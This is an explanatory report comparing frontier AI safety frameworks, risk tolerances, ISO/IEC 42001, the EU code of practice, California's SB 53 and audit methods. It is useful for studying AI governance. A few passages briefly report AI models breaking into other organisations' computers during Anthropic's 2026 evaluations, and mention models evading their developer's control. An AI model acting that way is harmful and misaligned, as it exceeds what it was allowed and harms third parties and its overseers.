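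Suppose a developer gives a model to 50 vetted engineers at a power company, and a competitor offers an equally capable model as a free download. Both models cross the same capability threshold, but the download is far more dangerous. If software companies fixed most of the flaws the models can find, the risk would fall even though neither model had changed.

A threshold also means that the required safeguards change suddenly even when ability increases gradually. A model just below Critical can be developed without the Critical safeguards, but a slightly more capable one can't, although the difference in risk between them may be tiny.

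Some thresholds include figures for the speed of AI progress. These figures don't measure risk, because nobody has worked out how much harm a given speed would cause. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement includes a model that produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months. Under the current Anthropic policy, a model can reach the threshold for automated research if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. If the usual improvement over some period is ninefold, doubling the speed makes it 81-fold, since the ninefold improvement happens twice.

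They are also hard to apply. Anthropic has revised its research threshold twice since February and says it has proven difficult to put into practice. The July revision established that a large speedup from AI tools does not count as crossing the threshold if other causes slow research down enough that the overall rate doesn't increase. In February, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the earlier research threshold that applied then, but said that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

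Developers still use thresholds because they can test a model on a hacking task today, but they can't test how many criminal groups will try to attack a hospital next year.

### A limit on the risk itself

In aviation, the limit applies to the accident. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which requires that catastrophic failures, those that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely, occur less than once per billion flight hours. An airline with 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would take about 3,300 years to fly a billion hours.

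The regulator sets this figure, so a manufacturer can't decide for itself that a new aircraft is safe enough. Campos and colleagues argue that regulators should eventually set limits for AI in the same way, through a democratic process. Until then, they say, developers should publish their own limits, consult the public about them, and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. When Campos and colleagues wrote, no AI developer had explicitly set such a limit. Each had set one only implicitly, through its choice of safeguards, and outsiders could rarely work out what it was.

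Their proposal, which SaferAI later turned into its criteria for scoring frameworks, has three parts:

- **Risk tolerance** is the most risk the developer will accept, preferably as a probability and a severity over a period of time. If the severity is hard to put into figures, the developer can attach a probability to a described event. One example in the paper is a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. (The 10% is only an illustration, and most people would probably want a much lower limit.)
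- **A key risk indicator** is something the developer can measure that shows how dangerous the model is before safeguards, such as its score on a set of hacking tasks.
- **A key control indicator** is something the developer can measure that shows how well the safeguards work, such as the share of attacks they stop.

A risk model lets a developer work out how good its safeguards have to be, given its risk tolerance and the AI model's measured ability. Suppose, with invented figures, that a certain score on the hacking tasks corresponds to a 2% chance per year that someone uses the model to cause a disaster. Safeguards that stop 90% of this risk leave 2% × 0.1 = 0.2%. If the developer's tolerance is 0.1%, it needs safeguards that stop 95%.

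| Invented case | Yearly risk without safeguards | Share stopped | Residual risk | Within 0.1%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model and safeguards | 2% | 90% | 0.2% | No |
| Current model, better safeguards | 2% | 95% | 0.1% | Yes, just |
| More capable model, better safeguards | 4% | 95% | 0.2% | No |
| Less capable model, current safeguards | 1% | 90% | 0.1% | Yes, just |

Going from 90% to 95% halves what gets through. If the next model doubles the risk again, the developer needs 97.5%. A developer that can't improve its safeguards has to limit the model's ability or stop development until it has better ones. Campos and colleagues think developers will often face this choice, because few safeguards exist for the most serious risks.

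The scheme would also let developers set the tolerance, build the risk model and choose both indicators before the final training run, leaving only measurement and open-ended red-teaming for the busy weeks before release. An auditor would then have a figure that the developer committed to before seeing the results.

### Why nobody can fill in the figures

No developer can yet fill in that table for a real model with confidence. The 2% depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how often the model would make the difference between failure and success. Because there are hardly any past cases to count, Campos and colleagues suggest asking a panel of experts. The experts might be asked, for instance, which tasks a model would have to complete before a criminal group became 10 percentage points more likely to get malware into a large company. Their answers would connect the test score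 to real-world risk, but they would still be estimates, and a few disagreements about the chain of events can change the result enormously.

Developers already measure how often their safeguards work, but a measured rate can't simply replace the 90% in the table. Astra's refusal rate of 91.5% is close to that figure, but it applies to a set of requests that OpenAI chose, and a real attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of getting through at least once. Attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other safeguards behind the refusals, so the true figure could be far lower. It could also be higher for an expert who has found a reliable trick.

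The attackers who get past safeguards may also be the most dangerous. Safeguards that stop 95 careless amateurs and miss five experienced professionals block 95% of attackers, but may prevent very little of the harm.

Choosing the 0.1% requires the authority to decide how much danger the public should accept, but no measurement. A company that profits from releasing the model is poorly placed to make that choice, because a low tolerance could block its best product and a high one would look terrible in the press. This may be partly why developers prefer phrases like "sufficiently minimize".

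These are good reasons to treat any figures as rough, but weaker reasons to withhold them, because critics could at least dispute published figures one by one. Murray and colleagues make this argument for their cyberattack models.

### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

Developers often estimate how much risk their own model adds instead of the total risk. The result depends on the baseline, as it does in OpenAI's "net new" test. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons also uses the tools available in 2021 as a baseline, and Anthropic gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline for novel biological and chemical weapons. Both of these baselines are fixed, whereas one that includes competitors' models changes with every release.

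Suppose, again with invented figures, that the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 1% before any developer releases a model that could help. Five developers then release models one after another, and each adds half a percentage point. If each developer compares the risk with what it was just before its own release, all five can truthfully report an increase of half a point, even though the yearly chance has risen from 1% to 3.5%. If the baseline were fixed at the level before the first release, the fifth developer would have to report an increase of 2.5 points.

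The moving baseline is useful when a developer decides what to do, because holding back a model may prevent very little harm if anyone can already download a similarly dangerous one. But the public is exposed to the total risk, so a developer that reports only the marginal risk leaves out the more important figure.

In a blog post quoted in *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), OpenAI said it might change its framework's requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It would also keep its safeguards "more protective". These conditions are useful, and an auditor could easily check the public announcement. But several small adjustments could each pass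 the test on overall risk and still add up to a large increase, unless OpenAI measured them all from the same starting point.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Since its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic's policy has relied less on fixed thresholds and much more on Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months. The reports cover all released models and some that the company uses only internally, such as any that do large-scale research autonomously.

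Under version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026, each report has to explain how Anthropic chose its threat models, what its tests found, and which safeguards it has. For every threat model, Anthropic analyses the absolute risk that remains with those safeguards in place. It then assesses the overall risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. It also has to discuss noteworthy cases where its safeguards changed or differed from the previous report's description. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis.

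Anthropic's own experts write the report, and colleagues check it for gaps and weak methods. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what happens to the models. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally hear about the decision afterwards, but both must approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk. Anthropic must also describe how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', and it promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the marginal risk is small. These disclosures address much of the moving baseline problem, at least for readers of the reports.

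The policy still has capability thresholds, but crossing one no longer automatically commits Anthropic to every protection it considers necessary. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop novel biological weapons, Anthropic promises at least its existing level of protection, known as ASL-3. It recommends that the industry do more, probably including security strong enough to stop very capable attackers from stealing a model, but it can't promise to meet that recommendation by itself. The policy is unusually frank about the difference between what the company thinks is needed and what it has committed to do.

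Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who assessed version 3.0 for GovAI, were rather negative about it at first but became more positive. They were mainly concerned about the loss of the pause commitment, which they think makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Admitting to a high risk in a report and justifying the release anyway won't attract the same attention as a pause. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

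But Williams and Freund also note that the old commitment was always conditional. The first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless competitor, and the second version broadened this to cover any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The old thresholds also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed one, since admitting it could lead to very expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund think it is better to be honest about such limits than to retain a promise the company won't honor, and they value the reports' account of why Anthropic decided to go ahead.

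That incentive is a strong argument for the change, because a threshold is of little use if the company applying it loses money whenever it finds that a model has crossed it. But the Risk Reports have a related problem, because Anthropic assesses its own risk, decides whether the benefits are worth it, and usually chooses what to redact. The policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances. It also sets no numerical risk tolerance, so no level of risk would require Anthropic to conclude in a report that it should stop.

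Anthropic can still pause development, and its policy still includes two conditional promises to do so. If it has a clear lead with a model capable of automating top-level research, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards for such models and it needs time to match them. Both promises depend on Anthropic knowing a great deal about its competitors, and the company expects that it often won't know enough.

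### OpenAI's unpublished revision

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published its revised Preparedness Framework by 1 December 2026, more than three months after announcing it. At the end of September, the company said it was working on a framework to codify its new training practices, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI also acknowledged that it would be hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

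The April 2025 version is therefore still the latest available, although OpenAI has changed much of what it does. An auditor would have to piece together the current rules from that document, the Frontier Governance Framework and a series of blog posts. It isn't always clear whether a blog post describes a lasting commitment or only what OpenAI was doing at the time.

At the end of November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that developers adopt shared capability thresholds and demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each one. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment because a cautious company could fall behind the others, and shared thresholds could help with that problem. OpenAI wants to base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and partly on other evaluations. The first threshold would require developers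 to show that they can still monitor the model.

Perplexity is even further from a measure of risk than a hacking test, because how well a model predicts text doesn't show what harm someone could do with the model. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which draws on reporting by TechCrunch, Pachocki accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect the improvement that models get from reasoning step by step. OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

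## What standards, codes and laws require of risk identification

A developer can change its own safety framework, but not the rules set by standards bodies and legislators. Those rules vary in how much they require of risk identification. ISO/IEC 42001, the international management-system standard for AI, sets out a process in some detail but names no risk that every organisation must look for. The European code of practice names four such risks. California requires large developers to publish their own rules and follow them.

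### The clauses on risk in ISO/IEC 42001

ISO published ISO/IEC 42001 as *Information technology* (2023), and the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it unchanged as *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). It applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI, including both frontier developers and, for example, a building-supplies company that uses an email assistant. ISO standards use "shall" for requirements, "should" for recommendations and "can" for possibilities. An auditor can record a failure to meet a requirement.

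According to its introduction, the standard "avoids specific guidance on management processes". An organisation can build its risk management from other standards, accepted frameworks and its own experience.

Under clause 4, the organisation decides and records what its management system covers. It must consider the purpose of its AI systems and the requirements of people with an interest in them, but it chooses which of those requirements to address. A developer could therefore include its customer-service chatbot and leave out its most capable model.

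Clause 6.1.1 requires the organisation to have criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, but does not set them. The organisation then determines its risks based on the system's field of use, its intended use, and the organisation's own circumstances. This works well for an assistant that answers customers' emails, but less well for a general-purpose model, which has no single intended use and could help with things nobody intends, such as making a nerve agent.

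The main requirements for risk assessment are in clause 6.1.2. The organisation has to establish a process that:

- fits its AI policy and AI objectives;
- is designed so that repeated assessments can produce "consistent, valid and comparable results";
- identifies risks that help or hinder its AI objectives;
- analyses the possible consequences for the organisation, individuals and societies, the realistic likelihood "where applicable", and the level of risk;
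- compares the results with its criteria and decides which risks to treat first.

The organisation must keep records of this process and, under clause 8.2, of the results of every assessment. It must repeat the assessment at planned intervals and when significant changes occur or are proposed. An auditor can easily fail an organisation that has no criteria or no records. But the requirement to identify risks is one line of the clause, and that line doesn't specify how to look for them or how thoroughly.

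### "Consistent, valid and comparable"

The line about results gives an auditor more to work with. The standard doesn't define "consistent", "comparable" or "valid", but the words have fairly natural meanings. Results are consistent if a second team with the same information would reach much the same conclusions. They are comparable if someone can usefully set this year's results beside last year's, or one model's beside another's. They are valid if they reflect the real risks. Results can be consistent and comparable without being valid, like readings from a thermometer that is always three degrees too high.

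Validity matters most for a list of risks and is the hardest of the three to judge. Consistency doesn't establish validity, since a developer could get perfectly consistent results by copying the same competitor's headings every year. An auditor who doubts that a list is valid needs evidence, such as a serious incident in the developer's records that matches no risk on the list.

The process only has to be designed so that repeated assessments "can" produce consistent, valid and comparable results, so two assessments that disagree wouldn't by themselves prove a failure. ISO/IEC 27001, the older standard for information security, is stricter and requires the process to ensure that repeated assessments do produce such results. The weaker requirement may be realistic for AI, given how far experts' estimates can differ. An auditor can still ask what the developer did to make its results repeatable,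 for example whether it wrote down what "likely" means.

### Controls and the statement of applicability

Clause 6.1.3 covers risk treatment. The organisation chooses its controls (measures that change a risk or keep it where it is) and compares them with the 38 controls in Annex A to check that it hasn't missed a necessary one. It then writes a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and gives reasons for including or excluding controls. Designated managers approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risk.

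Most of the controls in Annex A concern documents, responsibilities and procedures. They include a written AI policy, a way for staff to report concerns, records of where data came from, and monitoring of the system in use. None targets a particular catastrophe, as a filter for questions about pathogens would. The organisation doesn't have to use all 38 controls and can design its own. It must consider Annex B's guidance on them, but the statement doesn't have to record which parts it followed.

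The statement of applicability is useful to an auditor because the organisation has to explain why it left out any controls, whereas developers rarely explain omissions in their safety frameworks. But the requirement doesn't extend to omitted risks. A developer with no procedure for telling users about incidents has to justify that, but it can leave manipulation off its list of risks without explanation. A note to ISO's definition adds that the statement must reflect all identified risks and their controls. An auditor can therefore use it to trace each identified risk to a control, but not to find risks that nobody identified.

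Annex C comes closest to a list of risks. It describes 11 objectives an organisation might have, such as fairness, privacy and safety, and seven sources of risk:

- a complex environment;
- a lack of transparency;
- the level of automation;
- the data used for machine learning;
- faulty hardware;
- problems during the system's life, such as poor maintenance;
- technology that is immature, or so familiar that people become complacent.

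The annex contains no requirements and isn't meant to be exhaustive. None of the seven sources is a person misusing the model, so a developer could work through them all without considering someone who wants to grow a pathogen.

This probably reflects the range of organisations the standard was written for. The organisations cited by the AI Standards Hub, a British programme on AI standards, wanted to control risks such as bias, results that nobody can explain, blind trust in a system's output, and hallucination. These are sensible concerns for a bank or a hospital, but a frontier developer could list the same four, meet the standard's requirement to identify risks, and still miss the risks that safety frameworks exist to manage.

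### Impact assessment

Clause 6.1.4 requires a second assessment of how a system's deployment, intended use and "foreseeable misuse" could affect individuals, groups and societies. The organisation must document the result and consider it in the risk assessment.

Annex B adds areas to consider, including health, human rights, employment, national security and misinformation for political gain. The organisation should analyse how people could misuse AI systems to harm society, and consult experts where necessary to understand the effects on individuals. The assessment can include identifying sources, events and outcomes, much as in ISO 31000.

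A frontier developer that followed all this advice would probably identify both biological weapons and manipulation as risks. If it missed either, an auditor could cite the words "foreseeable misuse" in clause 6.1.4, and would have to show that the misuse was foreseeable. That would be easy for manipulation, since Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all list it, but much harder for a risk that no developer has described yet.

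### What the organisation decides for itself

The standard combines a requirement with a free choice at almost every step:

| Matter | What ISO/IEC 42001 requires | What the organisation chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A written scope | Which AI systems to include |
| Meaning of risk | A view of risk suited to its context | Whether to use a narrower definition, such as the one in Guide 51 |
| Criteria | A distinction between acceptable and unacceptable risks | Where to draw the line |
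| Identification | A process that identifies risks to its AI objectives | The objectives, the technique, who takes part and when to stop looking |
| Analysis | Consequences, a level of risk and, where applicable, likelihood | The scales, the evidence and whether to use numbers |
| Timing | Assessments at planned intervals and after significant changes | The length of the interval and what counts as significant |
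| Competence | Evidence that the people doing the work are competent | What competence the work needs |
| Treatment | A comparison with Annex A and a statement of applicability | The controls and how much residual risk to accept |

*Understanding ISO 42001* (Manimbo, 2026) confirms that the standard doesn't mandate specific technical approaches. Manimbo regards this as a strength because many AI failures come from organisational weaknesses such as unclear accountability or poor monitoring. He works for Schellman, a firm that sells ISO 42001 audits, but he has a point. Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations, for example, might not have reached real organisations if someone had been responsible for checking each test environment. A management system can fix that kind of problem without prescribing a technique for finding risks.

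### Advice and certification

ISO/IEC 42001 refers organisations to ISO/IEC 23894 for help with risk management. ISO describes the latter as guidance that any organisation can adapt to its own context. The European edition, ISO (2024), draws on ISO 31000 and extends it to concerns specific to AI.

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) describes some of the extra detail in ISO/IEC 23894. Under the standard, an organisation that sets risk criteria should consider how to define and measure consequences and likelihood, keep its measurements consistent, and treat several risks that occur together or in sequence. It should also review public information about similar systems on the market, which would have given a developer good reason to study its competitors' accidents in 2026.

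ISO/IEC 42005 gives similar guidance for impact assessments. According to a comparison by NIST, the US standards institute, it has headings for reasonably foreseeable impacts, including those of misuse, and for monitoring and review. The comparison lists nothing in ISO/IEC 42005 that corresponds to the part of NIST's own framework on prioritising and responding to risks. So the standard can help a developer describe a possible harm, but the developer needs another source to decide what to do about it.

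ISO/IEC 42001 is the only one of these three documents that an organisation can be certified against. The other two contain advice, so an organisation could ignore them and still be certified. The same is true of IEC 31010, the catalogue of hazard analysis techniques. An auditor who finds that a developer has never used any of these techniques can mention it, but can record a failure only if the developer has not met a requirement (a "shall") in ISO/IEC 42001.

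Certification runs in a three-year cycle. Manimbo describes a full audit in several phases in the first year, then smaller surveillance reviews in the next two. A frontier developer may release several models between visits. ISO/IEC 42006 sets separate requirements for the certifiers.

### Risks to the organisation and harm to others

The line in clause 6.1.2 on identifying risks concerns risks to the organisation's own AI objectives, so it may miss harms to other people that don't affect those objectives. This problem would remain even if the standard prescribed an excellent technique for identifying risks.

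Suppose the building-supplies company's only objective for its email assistant is to answer 90% of customers within an hour. A broken mailbox connection and a long approval queue are both risks to that objective. But if the assistant leaks the customer list and a criminal defrauds 40 customers, the company may still answer on time and meet its objective.

Suppose a frontier developer's objective is to release a model by June and win customers with it. If the model helped a terrorist group, that would threaten the objective mainly through the resulting scandal. The developer would then have less reason to worry about an attack that nobody could trace to its model, even if it killed as many people as one that could be traced.

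The standard partly answers this objection. Its analysis step covers consequences for individuals and societies, although only for risks the organisation has already identified. Its impact assessment covers harm to others directly. An organisation can also make safety one of its objectives, as Annex C suggests, or adopt the Guide 51 definition of risk. The objection is therefore stronger against the line on identification than against the standard as a whole. But the organisation only has to "consider" the results of the impact assessment, and its managers can accept a risk that other people will bear.

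The EU's AI Act starts from harm to people. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, places the Act alongside other product legislation and says it defines requirements that high-risk AI systems must satisfy to guarantee their safety. On this approach, a customer-service assistant would be judged by whether it is safe for customers, not by the company's response times. A standard that supports the Act therefore has to address harm to people whether or not that harm affects the organisation's goals. ISO/IEC 42001 starts from the organisation's objectives, which are too narrow for this purpose, and that is a good reason not to treat a certificate as proof of compliance with the Act.

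### The European standard still in draft

The Joint Research Centre's brief of 24 October 2024 describes what the European standards should look like. Whittaker points out in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* that the brief gives its authors' views, not necessarily the Commission's.

These are harmonised standards, which translate legal requirements into technical specifications. The Commission requests them, and European standards organisations write them. Once the Commission has assessed a standard and published it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers. This is called a presumption of conformity.

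Two of those organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee for AI in June 2021. The committee works with the ISO and IEC subcommittee that wrote ISO/IEC 42001. In May 2026 the European Commission's *General FAQ* still listed the risk management standard, prEN 18228, as in development. According to the *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), one workstream on AI standards aimed to involve more groups in writing them. That could affect the content, since a trade union may think of harms to workers that a committee of software companies would miss.

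CEN approved ISO/IEC 42001, ISO's *Information technology* (2023), as a European Standard on 13 March 2026. It made no changes to the text, and CEN's members had until September to give the standard national status. This approval does not by itself create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because a standard must first be assessed and published in the Official Journal. A developer could therefore truthfully advertise a certificate to a "European Standard" on AI without having that presumption.

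### Frameworks name risks, standards describe steps

An October 2025 memo by Ziosi and colleagues, led from the University of Oxford, compares the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft with risk management standards such as ISO 31000. It finds that the standards describe how to look for risks but don't specify any, while the frameworks usually begin with a set of risks and contain little about how to find them.

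ISO 31000 covers effects on vulnerable groups and the limits of what an organisation knows. Developers tended to leave out these limits, writing about highly uncertain risks without discussing how reliable their information was. OpenAI and Microsoft described their risk assessment as holistic, but it wasn't clear what that involved.

The standards assume that an organisation knows where and why people will use its system, which doesn't suit a general-purpose model well. The memo suggests that developers could specify this for their own internal use of a model, where the setting is well defined, and learn about use elsewhere through contracts and monitoring. Standards also change slowly. ISO reviews its standards every five years, whereas Anthropic has amended its policy several times in 2026.

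Safety frameworks include some useful practices that general risk management standards rarely contain. For example, developers promise stress tests by outsiders, and some run a quick check for early signs of a dangerous ability before deciding whether to test it fully.

Ziosi and colleagues want future standards to combine the two approaches. A developer would state its definition of risk and any baseline it uses, publish its criteria for including a risk, and explain how it looks for new ones. It would also explain what each technique contributed. For example, it would have to show how red-teaming led to particular risks on its list, not just report that it did red-teaming. This last proposal may help auditors most, because it would connect the list to work they can check, and the developer could still choose its techniques.

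The memo uses published frameworks from 2025, so it doesn't show what the companies did internally or include their later revisions. It also mostly omits ISO/IEC 42001, because that standard covers an organisation's management as a whole. But ISO/IEC 42001 also requires steps without naming the risks, so the same finding applies.

### The European code of practice

The harmonised standards cover high-risk AI systems, such as software that helps an employer choose between job applicants. The AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models, and developers of the most capable ones must assess systemic risks, which could affect society on a large scale. Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet these duties. The Future of Life Institute has listed the code's measures on risk identification alongside the companies' frameworks.

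Measure 2.1 combines a process with a list. In the process, a developer uses information that doesn't depend on the particular model to compile possible systemic risks, and analyses their nature and sources. The sources include what the model can do, what it tends to do, and its affordances, such as access to a mailbox.

The list contains four risks that a signatory must always identify, whatever the process finds: CBRN, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 left out persuasive models because the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood to include in the current commitments". Under the code, a signatory can't leave manipulation off its list for that reason, although it may still find after analysis that its model poses little risk. OpenAI can't use its test of whether a risk is measurable to exclude manipulation at this stage either.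 Its Frontier Governance Framework uses the same four categories as the code.

The other relevant measures concern what happens after a risk is on the list:

- **Scenarios.** Measure 2.2 requires "appropriate" scenarios for each identified risk. A developer would need at least one for manipulation, such as the campaign that talks parents out of vaccinating their children.
- **Open-ended testing.** Measure 3.2 calls for tests that look for unexpected behaviour, the limits of a model's capabilities, and emergent properties.
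- **Risk modelling.** Measure 3.3 requires "at least state-of-the-art methods", informed by the scenarios and by the data gathered during identification.

An auditor could quickly check whether a signatory had covered the four named risks and written a scenario for each. Deciding whether the scenarios were appropriate would take more expertise. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, broadly fitted a category OpenAI already had but matched none of its published scenarios.

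What counts as "state-of-the-art" changes over time, so developers may have to improve on their 2025 methods as others publish better ones. It is also hard to decide which methods qualify. A developer could defend STPA, a numerical model like those of Murray and colleagues, and perhaps a good series of expert workshops, but would have more trouble defending a single paragraph written after an afternoon's discussion.

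The code ensures that developers consider four risks. Whether they identify any others depends on how well they carry out the process, which leaves much of the same uncertainty as ISO/IEC 42001. Even so, a developer that copied its competitors' risk categories would have to produce scenarios, risk models and test results for them.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework if they have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using very large amounts of computing power.

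The law requires the framework to describe how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, uses outside assessors, and manages risks from its own internal use of models. The framework must also describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice. This makes documents such as ISO/IEC 42001 relevant under the law, but not compulsory.

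SB 53 also defines the catastrophic risks it covers. These are foreseeable and material risks that a developer's model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

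Manipulation isn't on that list. Maynard thought regulators in California and the European Union had both influenced OpenAI's decision to cover it again in May 2026, but the European code seems the more likely cause.

The state's attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own framework for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Developers have broken voluntary promises before. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without the model card it had promised, and doing the same today could be a violation.

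However, the penalty for breaking a commitment gives a developer's lawyers a reason to prefer words such as "may", which commit it to less. A developer can also change its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. Readers can then compare the versions and object, but the law doesn't require an outside audit of the framework or set a minimum standard for how thoroughly a developer must search for risks.

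### What each instrument fixes

None of these documents sets a maximum level of risk, as the US aviation regulator does with its limit on catastrophic failures per flight hour. They differ mainly in whether they fix the steps, the risks or the quality of the method:

| Instrument | Process | List of risks | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Required, with records | None required; seven sources of risk suggested | Free choice | No set level of safety; assessments designed so that they can give consistent, valid and comparable results |
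| ISO/IEC 23894 | Advice on risk management | None required | Free choice | None |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Advice on impact assessment | None required | Free choice | None |
| EU code of practice | Required of signatories | Four named risks, plus any others the process finds | No named technique, but modelling must be at least state of the art | No numerical limit on risk |
| SB 53 | A published framework on set subjects | A definition of catastrophic risk limited to certain kinds of incident | Free choice | The developer must follow its own framework |

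## How outside auditors examine a safety framework

Although California's SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit, outsiders can examine a developer in at least four ways, and each answers a different question:

| Examination | Question | Main evidence | Access | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification audit | Does the management system meet ISO/IEC 42001? | Policies, risk assessments, records and interviews | Documents and staff within the certified scope | A certificate, or failures to correct first |
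| Assurance engagement | Is a particular claim by the developer correct, judged by set criteria? | Whatever supports the claim | Depends on how much confidence the readers need | A written opinion |
| Compliance review | Did the developer do what its framework promises? | Anything from organisation charts to system logs | Agreed with the developer | A grade or finding for each promise |
| Expert review | Is the developer's risk assessment right? | The assessment, its test results and its reasoning | Ideally the full report and the model | Agreement or disagreement, with reasons |

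A good result in one kind of audit doesn't guarantee a good result in another. A developer can hold a certificate and still violate its framework, or keep every promise in a framework that leaves out a serious risk.

### Certification audits

Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 has two stages, which Tamura (2025) describes in *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. In the first, which takes one or two days, the auditors mainly read documents, including the scope, the required policies, the methods for assessing risks and impacts, and the statement of applicability. The second stage usually follows 4 to 12 weeks later and lasts from three days to nine or more. The auditors then check whether the management system works in practice by meeting the people responsible for each control and looking at how the organisation monitors its own performance and corrects mistakes.

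If the auditors find a problem in the first stage, they report it as an area of concern, which the organisation can fix before the second stage. A problem that remains may become a nonconformity, meaning a failure to meet a requirement. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, a major nonconformity is one that affects the system's ability to achieve its intended results. The organisation must correct a major nonconformity before it can be certified, but for a minor one it only needs an acceptable plan for correcting it. Auditors can also point out opportunities for improvement, which the organisation does not have to act on.

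During the certificate's three years, each yearly surveillance audit takes about a third as long as the initial certification audit. The initial audit covers the whole system and every Annex A control in scope, but surveillance auditors often check only a sample.

Suppose a developer carried out 40 risk assessments last year and the auditors pick eight at random. If the developer did ten of the 40 badly, the auditors have about a 92% chance of picking at least one of those ten. If it did only one badly, their chance of picking it is 20%. Sampling is therefore better at finding widespread carelessness than a single exception. That suits a company that processes thousands of similar invoices better than an AI developer, where one misconfigured test environment can let a model attack other people's computers.

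### What ISO/IEC 42006 asks of certifiers

Certifiers have their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO (2025) published in July 2025. BSI (2025), the British standards body, said at the time that hundreds of British firms were offering AI assurance services, many of them provided by AI developers, and that qualified auditors were scarce. It warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers. BSI also sells ISO/IEC 42001 certification, so it benefits if customers distrust its less established competitors, but the concern about the providers' independence is fair.

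Under ISO/IEC 42006, a certifier can't advise its certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It can't carry out their internal audits either, even under another name. It may mention a weakness it notices during an audit but not recommend a specific solution. It can't outsource the work to another organisation, although it can bring in individual outside auditors and technical experts.

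Each auditor needs an education equivalent to university level, four years of practical work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI systems. Auditors also need recent auditing experience and 24 hours of training. The team as a whole must know all the controls in ISO/IEC 42001 and be familiar with the guidance on risk and impact assessment. It must also be able to trace signs of an incident that seriously harmed people back to the part of the management system that failed. This skill would be useful at a developer whose models had broken into other organisations.

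These requirements are reasonable for an audit of a bank's chatbot, but an auditor with one year of AI experience could meet them and still be unable to judge whether a developer had searched properly for ways to misuse a model in biology. The competence rules don't mention a biosecurity specialist, though a demanding certifier could insist on one, because the certifier must define what further knowledge the team needs for the client's field and technology.

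Under ISO/IEC 42006, the certifier also asks before the audit what material the client has to withhold as confidential or sensitive, such as source code or raw data. It then decides whether it can audit the system adequately without that material. If it can't, the audit has to wait until the two sides agree on access. At a frontier developer, the withheld material might include detailed threat scenarios, and the certifier would have to judge how much they matter without reading them.

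### Anthropic's certificate

Anthropic (2025) announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate on 13 January 2025 and described itself as one of the first frontier developers to have one. Schellman, where both Tamura and Manimbo work, issued the certificate and is accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board. ISO/IEC 42006 came out about six months later, so the audit took place before certifiers had any international rules specific to AI.

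Anthropic called the certificate independent validation that it had "a comprehensive framework to identify, assess and mitigate potential risks". That fairly describes a process, but the certificate isn't evidence that Anthropic had identified the right risks.

A certificate also applies only to the activities within its scope. The software company ServiceNow limits its certificate to the management system behind its own AI products, including the agents and tools in them. Anthropic's announcement refers only to "our AI management system", and Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) confirms the certification without giving a scope. To find out whether the scope includes testing and internal research as well as the products Anthropic sells, readers need the certificate itself, which Anthropic provides through its online Trust Center. This matters because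 Anthropic's break-ins of 2026 happened during evaluations, which a scope limited to its products would have left out.

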